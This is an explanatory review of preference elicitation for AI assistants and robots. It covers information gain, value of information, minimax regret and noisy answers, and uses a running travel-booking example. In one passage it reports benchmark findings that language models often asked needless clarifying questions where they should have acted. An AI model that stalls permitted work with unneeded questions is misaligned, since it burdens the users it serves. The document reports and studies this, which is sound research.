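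A question can be too hard to answer when its options differ only slightly. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that wants to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's favourite. Asking about 4.9 against 5.1 splits the range in half, which would be ideal if the user could see the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and if the user's dislike grows with the square of the distance from the favourite speed, this question gains only 0.19 bits. Asking about 2 against 8 also splits the range at 5, but gains 0.96 bits. In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, and people who worked with a real robot found the information-gain questions easier.

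### Options at the right distance

The same calculation shows a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model. Asking about 0 against 10 gains 0.98 bits, slightly more than asking about 2 against 8, even though a robot moving at 0 metres per second never reaches the plate and one moving at 10 is as fast as a sprinter. The model treats the answer as almost certain because the values are so far apart, but a user who wants something in between may find both options so bad that the choice is arbitrary.

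Nadagouda and colleagues build this into the response model. They represent the user's ideal and the options as points in a space, and assume that the user prefers the closer option. If D(A) and D(B) are the squared distances of A and B from the ideal, the chance of choosing A depends on

(D(B) − D(A)) / (σ₀·√(D(A)² + D(B)²))

where σ₀ sets the overall amount of noise. The denominator grows as the options move away from the ideal, so distant options are harder to tell apart. Take a user whose ideal speed is 5.5, with σ₀ = 0.5 and a logistic curve like the one in Bradley-Terry. This user picks the closer speed 73% of the time for 4.9 against 5.1, 85% for 4 against 6, and only 63% for 0 against 10.

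Their method, Info-Synth, uses this model to construct a question directly instead of scoring every possible pair. It centres the two options on the current best estimate of the ideal, which makes both answers equally likely. It separates them along the direction where the estimate is most uncertain. If the assistant knows roughly where Maya wants to stay but not what she wants to pay, the two hotels should differ mainly in price. Finally, it searches for the distance between the options at which the user can answer most reliably, which is a moderate one.

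The ideal pair may not exist, since an assistant can only offer real hotels. Replacing each option with the nearest real one can produce a pair that differs in the wrong way or hardly differs at all. Nadagouda and colleagues' method, Info-Synth, instead looks for real pairs that resemble the ideal pair as a whole, and calculates the exact information gain only for those. With 100 items, it did as well as checking every pair and took less time, while a method based on the nearest items stopped improving early. On a dataset of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts, it again came close to an exhaustive search in much less time, though this test covered only one user. It also did best in every test of tuning a simulated robot's steering.

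These experiments compare ways of selecting questions. They don't measure whether people become less reliable as options get further from their ideal. That seems plausible for speeds, but less obvious for a choice between two terrible hotels when one is clearly worse.

### Information gain for neural networks

Calculating information gain requires a sample of hypotheses that fit the answers so far. For each hypothesis, the program compares its predicted chance of each answer with the sample's average. If all the hypotheses match the average, the question would provide no information. Drawing a good sample is easy when a hypothesis consists of five or ten weights, but much harder when the model of the user's values is a neural network, as it usually is for robots and language models.

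*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes this practical with a method called PreferenceEKF. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a best estimate and a table of how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the errors are related. The network in the paper's main experiments has two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone contain 4,096 numbers, and a full table for them would have almost 17 million entries. PreferenceEKF restricts the updates to 200 directions in which the network can change, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. It finds these directions by training the network briefly on a few initial answers and recording how its numbers change. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

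In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each and computer-generated answers that followed the Bradley-Terry model, PreferenceEKF predicted preferences at least as well as four established methods. It ran about five times as fast as the usual approach of training several separate networks, and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. It is faster mostly because the filter uses only the latest answer for each update, while the other methods go back over all earlier answers.

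Zhou and Biyik also tried selecting questions by how much the sampled networks disagreed and by the entropy of the predicted answer. Information gain was the only criterion whose questions did at least as well as random ones for all five methods. This fits the argument against volume removal, because the entropy of the predicted answer is information gain without subtracting the noise in the user's answers.

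One limitation of the filter is that its beliefs always have a single peak. Zhou and Biyik found that none of the methods did well on answers pooled from many people with different tastes, and they designed theirs for one person at a time. But one person's answers can also have two plausible explanations. If Maya says she would fly on a long trip with the children, the reason could be the distance or the children. A belief with a single peak would tend to favour a compromise in which both matter a little, which was not one of the original hypotheses.

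### Spending questions on undecided pairs

Most theoretical guarantees for selecting questions cover the worst case, so they are no stronger for a user with clear preferences than for one who finds the options nearly equal. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove the first guarantee for this setting that depends on the difficulty of the particular set of comparisons. Their goal is to predict the preferred option correctly in every pair.

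For each pair, the method calculates a confidence interval for the difference in value. Suppose the interval is 2 to 8 for one pair of hotels and −0.5 to 1 for another. The first interval lies entirely above zero, so it is already clear which hotel is better, and the exact size of the difference doesn't matter. The second interval contains zero, so that pair is still undecided. Many methods would ask about the first pair because its interval is wider. The simplest version of this method instead asks about the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero, which here is the second pair.

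The new rule can need far fewer answers. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a difference of 1 except one with a small difference ε. A rule based on width alone keeps asking about every pair until it settles the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. The new rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε² answers. With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

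Zhao and Jun also have a more elaborate version. They prove that the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a certain factor of the minimum for any method. That factor depends on the most one-sided pair. By their formula, it is about 1.4 if people choose the better option in that pair 90% of the time, and about 13 if they choose it 99% of the time.

In tests on human judgements of chatbot responses, the simple version predicted preferences more accurately than five other ways of selecting questions. One of the five, which always asks about the pair closest to a tie, started slowly and caught up later. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it did far worse than every other method because it kept asking about the hard pairs, which all depended on the same feature, and so learned little about the other features.

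This approach suits a company that collects thousands of judgements better than an assistant with one user. In the example with ten pairs, about 100 of the 110 answers compare the same two nearly equal options. Maya would not put up with that, and she would lose very little if the assistant ranked those two options wrongly.

### Starting from what earlier evidence missed

A prior can also come from earlier evidence, such as demonstrations or past bookings, but this evidence can suggest a preference the user doesn't have. In the coffee mug example, a robot that assumes the careless demonstrations reflect the user's preferences may conclude that the user doesn't mind the mug passing close to people. It then has to use its first questions to correct this belief.

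Merker and colleagues correct the prior before the robot asks anything. They use an earlier method to sort features into those the user demonstrated well, those the user neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads the robot to ask about them.

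In simulations with two scenes and 20 combinations of neglected features, the corrected prior improved the robot's behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard prior. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The corrected prior also did better than keeping the standard prior and aiming the questions at the neglected features. This suggests that the standard prior's false beliefs cause much of the robot's poor behaviour, and that asking about the neglected features isn't enough to correct those beliefs quickly.

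The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior and these explanations each improved learning, and they helped more together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't clearly prefer them, and some wanted to weigh all the features themselves. The simulations suggest a reason to do so. When only one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. Someone who considers only the distance to people can't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright.

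All of this depends on sorting the features correctly, but in the study with people, the robot received the correct list. If the robot wrongly treats a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it throws away good evidence and has to ask for it again.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Bayesian updating divides all the probability among the hypotheses the assistant started with. If none of them is true, their probabilities still add up to 1, and the assistant can become very confident in a wrong one.

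Suppose Maya flies in summer and takes the train in winter, but none of the assistant's three original hypotheses involves the season. The assistant asks its questions in July without naming a month, and Maya answers with July in mind. She says she would fly on a long trip, both with the children and alone. The assistant now assigns 91% probability to the hypothesis that she flies when the trip is long. If it then asks about a short trip with the children, she says "plane" again, and the probabilities of the distance and children hypotheses change to 59% and 40%. All three answers were true, but the assistant can explain them only by assuming that at least one was a mistake.

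A question about a short solo trip would expose the problem, because all three hypotheses predict the train and Maya would say "plane". But since the hypotheses all predict the same answer, the question's information gain is exactly zero. An assistant that selects questions by information gain will never ask it as long as any other question has positive information gain.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse the general problem. Active learning relies on the model twice, to select the questions and to interpret the answers, so a flawed model does damage in both places. They divide the squared error of a learned model into three parts:

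- *Misspecification bias.* This is the error of the best model available, and no choice of questions can reduce it.
- *Estimation bias.* This is the distance between the learned model and the best one available.
- *Amplification.* This depends on whether those two errors point in the same direction.

Say the assistant estimates how much extra Maya would pay for a direct train. The best available model's estimate is 2 euros too high, and the learned model's estimate is another euro higher. The squared error is 3² = 9, made up of 4 for misspecification, 1 for estimation and 4 for amplification. If the learned model's estimate is a euro lower instead, the errors partly cancel, and the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

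Tang and colleagues also show that the possible error grows when the questions don't resemble the situations in which the model will make predictions. Their bound multiplies the error by the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency among the questions. If half of Maya's trips are short ones she takes alone, but only one question in twenty is about such a trip, this factor is at least ten. Information gain doesn't account for this ratio or for amplification. Their method adds a term for each, and in their experiments it did better than selecting questions for information alone, for resemblance alone, or for both without the amplification term.

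A simpler precaution for an assistant with a short list of hypotheses is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it gives 5% to a hypothesis under which Maya is equally likely to choose the train or the plane on any trip. Asking about a short trip alone then gains about 0.03 bits, and if she says "plane", the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to 21%. But 0.03 bits is still far less than the other questions offer at the start, so the assistant should also occasionally ask about a common kind of trip, even when it thinks it knows the answer.

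## Choosing questions by their effect on the decision, and knowing when not to ask

Suppose Maya's next trip is short and she travels alone. The assistant still has its three original hypotheses: she always takes the train, she flies if the trip is long, or she flies if the children come. It could gain a full bit of information by asking about a long trip with the children. But under all three hypotheses, she would take the train for a short trip alone, so the assistant will book the train whatever it asks and whatever she answers.

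### What an answer is worth

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty about Maya's preferences. The value of information measures how much better the assistant can act once it has the answer. Decision theorists worked out the idea in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability of hypothesis θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a to the user if θ is true. An assistant that acts now picks the action with the highest expected value:

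V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)

An answer y to question q changes the probabilities to b_y, and perhaps the best action too. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y)·V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant picks the question with the highest value and asks it only if that value outweighs the time and effort required of the user.

Now suppose Maya's next trip is long and she travels alone. The right booking is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. The train is right under two of the hypotheses, with a total probability of 0.7, so booking it now has an expected value of 7 points.

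| Trip in the question | Information gain, no errors | Value, no errors | Value, 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| long, alone | 0.88 bits | 3 points | 2 points |
| long, with children | 1 bit | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| short, with children | 0.72 bits | 0 points | 0 points |

The most informative question, whether Maya would fly on a long trip with the children, is not the most valuable one. If she says yes, there is still a 40% chance that the children are the reason, and then the assistant would wrongly book a flight for her trip alone. The question about the short trip provides 0.72 bits but has no value, because the assistant would book the train whatever she answered. "Plane" would mean that she flies only with the children, and "train" would leave "always train" as the most likely hypothesis.

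The value also depends on the stakes. If the right booking were worth only 1 point, every value in the table would shrink to a tenth, and a question that lowers Maya's score by half a point would no longer be worthwhile. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would treat both cases alike. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a language model had to identify either an animal for a reward of 1 or a patient's disease for a reward of 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both versions. In the disease version, the model kept asking for several rounds longer with their method than with a fixed confidence threshold.

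Across this game, a flight-choice task and an online shop, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in one series of tests it did worse at the two highest penalties per question. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. If the method had estimated the value of its questions correctly, it would have scored at least 0 on average. The likely cause is the model's probabilities, which were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

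An assistant that looks only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. Suppose each question takes 1.5 points off Maya's total, and the assistant can ask only about trips with the children. Neither question alone gains enough to make up for that, so the assistant books the train at once. But it could ask about the long trip first, and about the short one only if she says "plane". It would then always book correctly, which gains 3 points and loses an average of 2.25 to the questions.

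### Acting first and letting the user correct it

If Maya can cancel for free, the assistant can also learn what she wants by booking the train, telling her, and changing the booking if she objects. Suppose a question subtracts 0.5 points and a correction subtracts 1. Asking only about the long trip gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points. Booking first gives 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 9.7 points, because she has to correct the assistant only 30% of the time. With a ticket she can't change, booking first gives only 7 points, so the assistant should ask.

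*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for language-model assistants built around this comparison. The model generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer possible questions and correct possible actions, and picks the question or action with the highest expected net value.

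In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often rated asking a question as no better than answering straight away. General-purpose reasoning models were less adaptable, and asked for clarification less often the more they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, so the burden of questions and corrections was an assumption. A real user may not notice a wrong booking, which would make acting first less attractive.

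### Regret when there are no probabilities

The value of information depends on probabilities, and the assistant may have no good basis for them. Minimax regret requires only the set of preferences that are still possible. Regret is the value the user loses when the assistant picks an option other than the best one. The assistant chooses the option whose largest regret across those possible preferences is smallest.

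*RIGA* (2023), which combines this criterion with a genetic algorithm, defines the criterion in three steps. Let X be the set of options, W the set of weights that fit the user's answers, and u_w(x) the value of option x under weights w.

- *Pairwise maximum regret.* PMR(x, y) = max over w in W of [u_w(y) − u_w(x)]. This is the most the user could lose by getting x instead of y.
- *Maximum regret.* MR(x) = max over y in X of PMR(x, y). This is the most the user could lose by getting x instead of any other option.
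- *Minimax regret.* MMR = min over x in X of MR(x). The assistant recommends the option that achieves this minimum.

Suppose Maya cares about comfort and speed, and the assistant scores each option from 0 to 10 on both. The train scores 8 for comfort and 3 for speed, and the plane scores 4 and 9. If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the train is worth 8 − 5w and the plane 4 + 5w. They are equally good when w = 0.4.

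The assistant knows only that w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If it books the train, the worst case is w = 0.8, where the plane is worth 8 and the train 4, a regret of 4. If it books the plane, the worst case is w = 0.2, where the train is worth 7 and the plane 5, a regret of 2. The assistant therefore books the plane.

The criterion doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case may be. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses the average instead of the maximum. It defines the pairwise expected regret of x against y as the average of max(0, u_w(y) − u_w(x)) over the probability distribution of the weights w. If every weight between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely, the expected regret is 1.33 for the train and 0.33 for the plane. The plane is still the better choice, but the average loss from booking it is much smaller than the worst-case loss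 of 2.

### Asking about the leading option and its strongest rival

Now add an express train, which is faster than the ordinary train but more crowded:

| Option | Comfort | Speed | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| train | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| plane | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| express train | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The express train has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is the best option only if w is between 1/3 and 1/2.

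The assistant can use the same calculation to choose its next question. The express train's regret reaches 1.2 when the plane is the alternative, so the assistant asks Maya to compare those two. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) develops a version of this approach called the current solution strategy. It considers only the preferences that affect the comparison between the recommended option and the alternative that causes its maximum regret.

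If Maya prefers the plane, w must be at least 0.5. The plane is then the best option for every remaining weight, so its regret is 0 and the assistant can book it. If she prefers the express train, w is at most 0.5. The express train still has the lowest maximum regret, but that regret has fallen to 0.8 and now comes from the comparison with the ordinary train.

The assistant uses a stopping rule with a threshold, δ, and stops asking questions once minimax regret drops to δ or below. With δ = 1, it books the express train and accepts that Maya might lose up to 0.8 points. With δ = 0, it asks her to compare the two trains. It then knows which option is best without needing to know her exact weight.

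The system can instead ask about whichever weight has the widest range of possible values, and cut that range in half. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two strategies in tasks that involve a series of decisions. Halving ranges reduced both the worst-case regret and the user's actual regret more slowly. It saves some computation because the system doesn't have to calculate regret to choose a question, but the system still has to calculate it to know when to stop.

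### When some answers are wrong

Minimax regret treats every answer as certain. Suppose Maya's true weight on speed is 0.3, so the ordinary train is best for her. If she mistakenly says she prefers the plane to the express train, the assistant rules out every weight below 0.5, including the true one. It books the plane and calculates a maximum regret of 0, although she loses 1 point.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage wrong answers do. Its simulated users chose from 1,000 options with three to six features and answered wrongly 10% of the time. Minimax regret with the current solution strategy found the user's favourite in only 28% to 60% of runs. It stopped after about 5 to 17 questions because it had wrongly ruled out the alternatives.

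Their own method can keep a set of weights even after an answer contradicts it. It draws 4,000 possible sets of weights and counts how many mistakes the user would have made if each set were the true one. It keeps the sets within two mistakes of the lowest count, asks about options that are best under many of them, and stops when the same option is best under all the remaining sets. When 10% of the answers were wrong, it found the favourite in 97% to 100% of runs, but took about 11 to 36 questions. When a quarter of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell to 88%.

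A Bayesian method that chose questions by approximating their value of information was about as accurate as the counting method and needed about as many questions. It took 2.6 to 5.5 seconds to process each question, while the fastest version of the counting method took about 0.04 seconds.

Another approach limits the total size of the errors instead of counting them. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives each answer k an error ε_k. If a user says she prefers x to y, the system concludes only that u(x) − u(y) > −ε_k. The errors can add up to at most Γ, which the designer sets based on how noisy they assume the answers are. The system then minimizes worst-case regret over all the weights that fit the answers within this limit.

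If Maya says she prefers the plane to the express train and Γ is 0.4, the assistant concludes that w is at least 0.4, not 0.5. It still books the plane, but now calculates a maximum regret of 0.4. The budget allows for hesitation between nearly equal options, but it doesn't cover the slip described above, because at w = 0.3 the express train is better than the plane by 0.8 points, twice the budget. Counting mistakes handles an occasional large slip better, since it ignores the size of the error.

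Vayanos and colleagues designed their method for decisions with serious consequences. Their main case is Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. The agency that allocates the housing has to weigh efficiency against fairness. It can choose between two policies but finds it very hard to describe its preferences in full. A worst-case guarantee covers all the preferences that fit the agency's answers, so the agency can see how bad the recommended policy could be by its own standards.

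### Aiming questions at the decision

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) made an early case in robotics for judging a system by its behaviour rather than its learned weights, because different weights can lead to the same best route. If a robot avoids a corridor whether the user's penalty for entering it is 5 or 50, there is no point in finding out the exact penalty. The method shows the user two routes, each of which is best under one plausible set of weights but performs badly under the set that favours the other. Either answer is therefore evidence against a route that could be a serious mistake.

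They compared this with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues. In a simulated building with 18 areas that the user wanted the robot to avoid or favour, the two methods estimated the weights equally badly. But the regret method found the best route in nearly every run after five questions. After eight, the information-gain method's routes were still about 15% worse than the best ones on average. In a simpler driving task with four features, the two methods ended up about equal.

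The regret questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks. In the simpler task, simulated users picked the better option 94% of the time with regret questions and 84% of the time with information-gain questions. These users followed the Bradley-Terry model, which may overstate how easily real people choose between two routes they dislike.

Information gain can be aimed at a decision by measuring only what an answer reveals about one quantity. In October 2026, Giordani and colleagues did this for the choice between two drugs for Parkinson's disease. They measured information about the probability that, among patients with the same characteristics, a clinician would prefer the first drug's result to the second's. If this probability is above one half, the first drug is the better choice. Their method gives a score of zero to a comparison that provides no information about this probability,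 even if the answer is hard to predict. This can happen when the comparison concerns a symptom that both drugs affect equally.

The test used 2,000 partly simulated patients with 13 symptoms and side effects, and a simulated clinician. When the drugs differed moderately, the method estimated the quantity more accurately after 80 comparisons than standard information gain did after 120. At 80 comparisons, its drug choices had about a quarter as much regret as those made with information gain. When the drugs had nearly identical effects, the two methods performed equally well.

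### Acting when every possible preference agrees

For Maya's short trip alone, the assistant didn't need to calculate the value of any question. It was enough that the train was best under every hypothesis. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, turn this into a general rule and test whether language models follow it. For each possible preference p, let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions (this Γ is unrelated to the error budget). The rule depends on the actions that all these sets share:

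R = ∩ Γ(p), over every p that fits what the user has said

If an action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the model should take it. If no action is acceptable under all of those preferences, but each one allows some action, the model should ask the question that shows which preference the user has. If the user's requirements rule out every action, no answer about preferences can help, so the model should propose relaxing a requirement.

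In one task, four residents choose between four apartments. The group wants the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is highest. Every resident ranks the first apartment third or better, and someone ranks each of the others last, so the first apartment wins. If the task hides one resident's preference between the first and third apartments, the first still wins whichever she prefers, because other residents already rank it third. The model should therefore act without asking. If the task instead hides her preference between the first and second, either could win, so the model should ask her. In another version, no apartment meets both the rent limit of 7,000 and the commute limit of 18 minutes, so the model should suggest a higher rent limit or a longer commute.

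The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 8,640 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 of them. The tasks come in pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of missing information or restriction, but only one calls for asking a question or relaxing a requirement. A model that always asked about missing preferences would get half of the preference tasks right but never both tasks in a pair.

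OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks and got both decisions right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted, which is about 14% of those tasks. It erred in fewer than 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a relaxed requirement. Claude 5 Sonnet also erred mostly in tasks where it should have acted, which accounted for 468 of its 551 errors.

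More explicit instructions about the response changed these results. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 2,160 of the tasks in three versions:

| Instructions | Right decision | Both right in a pair | Decision and content right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | 92.59% | 85.74% | 50.79% |
| exact fields for the response | 94.58% | 89.17% | 94.40% |
| exact fields and supporting evidence | 97.59% | 95.19% | 97.45% |

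The low figure of 50.79% is mostly due to unclear instructions. The checking program looked for the final action in a particular field, which the original instructions didn't always specify. Every response that relaxed a requirement failed the check, although the model had correctly decided to relax one each time.

The decisions themselves also improved. The supporting evidence could be a list of the best actions under each possible preference, which the model must compare to apply the rule. Writing out this list probably helped the model detect that the same action appeared every time. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made better decisions with each step. Adding a reminder about when to intervene made little difference once the instructions were explicit.

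When the acceptable actions are the ones with the highest value, a shared action exists exactly when minimax regret is 0. In that case, every question about preferences also has a value of 0. But if there is no shared action, an assistant following the rule asks even when the possible loss is tiny or the preference that would change the decision is very improbable. In the example with the express train and a regret of 0.8, a busy user might well prefer the assistant to go ahead without asking. The rule clearly identifies unnecessary questions, but the assistant also needs a threshold or a penalty for each question to decide which of the others are worth asking.

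### This booking or the next ones

A question that can't improve Maya's next booking may still improve later ones. If she will make five long trips alone this year, knowing whether she flies on them is worth up to 3 points per trip, or up to 15 in total.

Guarantees for one decision don't carry over to the next. After Maya says that she prefers the plane to the express train, booking the plane has a maximum regret of 0. If an even faster flight then appears, with a score of 2 for comfort and 10 for speed, the maximum regret of the old choice rises to 0.4, so her answer is no longer enough to decide. Similarly, in the robot experiments, doing well on one route through the building with 18 areas didn't predict doing well on another, because each route depended on different areas.

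In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) chose to learn the whole set of weights because the feasible policies for allocating donor hearts change with the supply of hearts, the patients and medical practice. They therefore asked people to compare hypothetical results of a whole policy, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list, whether or not any current policy could achieve them. The resulting weights can be used to judge future policies too.

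The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each, and one needed 74. Those who gave up stopped after about 8 questions on average. The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further questions. In simulation, a policy optimized for the average weights achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Asking forty questions is reasonable for a policy that affects thousands of patients, but few people would answer that many to have their train tickets booked.

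The assistant can usually wait to ask Maya about long trips until she next plans one, because the answer will be just as useful for that trip and all later ones. The question may also become unnecessary, if her other bookings reveal the answer or she has no more long trips to make. Asking early makes sense if she will be hard to reach later or if the assistant will have to book quickly. It also makes sense when she is already answering a related question, if adding another would bother her less than a separate interruption.

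None of these calculations helps if the true hypothesis is missing from the assistant's set. If Maya flies in summer but no hypothesis includes this, the assistant will book a train for her short trip in July and see no reason to ask. The simplest protection is to tell her what it is booking while she can still change it. If she objects, the assistant learns of a choice that none of its hypotheses predicted.

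## Deciding whether two conflicting choices reflect a mistake or a real difference

Suppose Maya does object. The assistant tells her it is booking a train for her short solo trip in July. She replies, "Can I have the 9:15 instead?", and the assistant records that she chose the 9:15 flight. In January she took the train for an equally short solo trip. The assistant's hypotheses involve only distance and children, so the two trips are identical in its model and the choices conflict.

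The season may explain the conflicting choices, but the assistant shouldn't assume so. If it added a new circumstance to its model after every surprising booking, the model would become as useless as one that records the date of every trip.

### Five explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Example | Question | What the answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slip or random variation | Maya tapped the wrong line, or hardly cares which she takes | Repeat the choice: "For a short trip alone in July, train or plane?" | If she switches back, the ordering stays and the July choice counts for less |
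| wording | The assistant quoted the flight time without the journey to the airport | Describe the same options differently | If her answer depends on the description, the pair becomes a gap |
| change of mind | She has grown tired of trains since January | "Which would you choose now for the January trip?" | Newer choices replace older ones |
| misreading | There is also a 9:15 train, and she meant that | "Did you mean the flight?" | The assistant corrects the record and the conflict disappears |
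| unrecorded circumstance | The trains are too hot in July | "What was different about the July trip?" | The circumstance becomes part of the description of outcomes |

It makes sense to check for a misreading first, because that takes one short question and the other questions are pointless if Maya never chose the flight. The question about what was different should come last. Any two trips differ in some way, so Maya can name a difference even if the July booking was a mistake.

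Slips alone produce many conflicts. If 10% of Maya's choices are wrong, two choices in identical circumstances will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In the memory experiment, people changed 32% of their judgements after three days. A 20% error rate would be enough to explain that.

Repeating the question is a fairly strong test. Suppose that before July, the assistant gives 95% probability to Maya preferring the train for short solo trips all year, and 5% to her preferring the plane in summer. With a 10% error rate, her choice of the plane in July lowers the probability that she prefers the train all year to 68%. If the assistant asks again, that probability falls to 19% if she says "plane" and returns to 95% if she says "train". This assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. A minute later, Maya may just repeat the answer she remembers giving, so the assistant learns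 more if it can wait a few days.

The assistant learns more still by asking again about both trips:

- *Plane in July, train in January.* The difference has appeared twice, so it is probably real, and the assistant can start looking for the circumstance behind it.
- *Plane for both.* Maya has changed her mind, or the January booking was the slip.
- *Train for both.* The July booking was a slip, or the assistant's wording caused it.
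- *Train in July, plane in January.* Her choices probably vary at random because she likes the two options about equally. She then loses little whichever one the assistant books.

To test for an effect of wording, the assistant can also show both descriptions together. In two older experiments, people faced a risky choice described in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. The share who took the risk after seeing both descriptions fell between the shares for each description alone. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who ran one of the experiments, concluded that if someone chooses differently under each description, the choices don't reveal what that person prefers. This is why such a pair is recorded as a gap in the table.

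### People who see that they broke their own rules

Whether a conflict is a mistake depends partly on what the person thinks of it afterwards. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes an experiment built around this idea. It counts a choice as a mistake if the choice breaks a rule the person wants to follow, and the person would no longer stand by the choice after understanding the conflict.

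Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first read 18 rules for making choices and decided, for each rule, whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Six rules were standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, and another six were the opposites of these axioms. For someone who chose A over B and B over C, the opposite of transitivity would require choosing C over A. The last six rules were meaningless and were included to hide the pattern.

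The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck selected lotteries from earlier studies that were likely to make people break the axioms. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

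| Axiom | Selected it | Selected its opposite | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| property α | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| same question, same choice | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| prefer the lottery with better odds | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
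| adding the same third lottery to both changes nothing | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| all six | about 85% | about 10% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining 3% of conflicts, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule.

People who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But when people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they usually corrected the choices and kept the axiom. By contrast, in 124 conflicts with the opposite rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

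The first three axioms matter most for an assistant because they cover the conflicts it is likely to find: a choice that changes when an unchosen option is removed, a circular preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and different answers to the same question. People corrected their choices in most of these cases. They left their choices unchanged in nearly half of the conflicts with the fourth and fifth axioms, which require comparing or combining probabilities.

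An unresolved conflict doesn't always mean that the person stands by both choices. Some participants may just have been tired. Overall, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where choosing for yourself cost $1, people selected more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

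### What held up in later tests

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment that tested 500 people on only one of the harder axioms, the one about adding the same third lottery. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. For this axiom, these revisions may therefore show little more than a willingness to go along with a rule on the screen.

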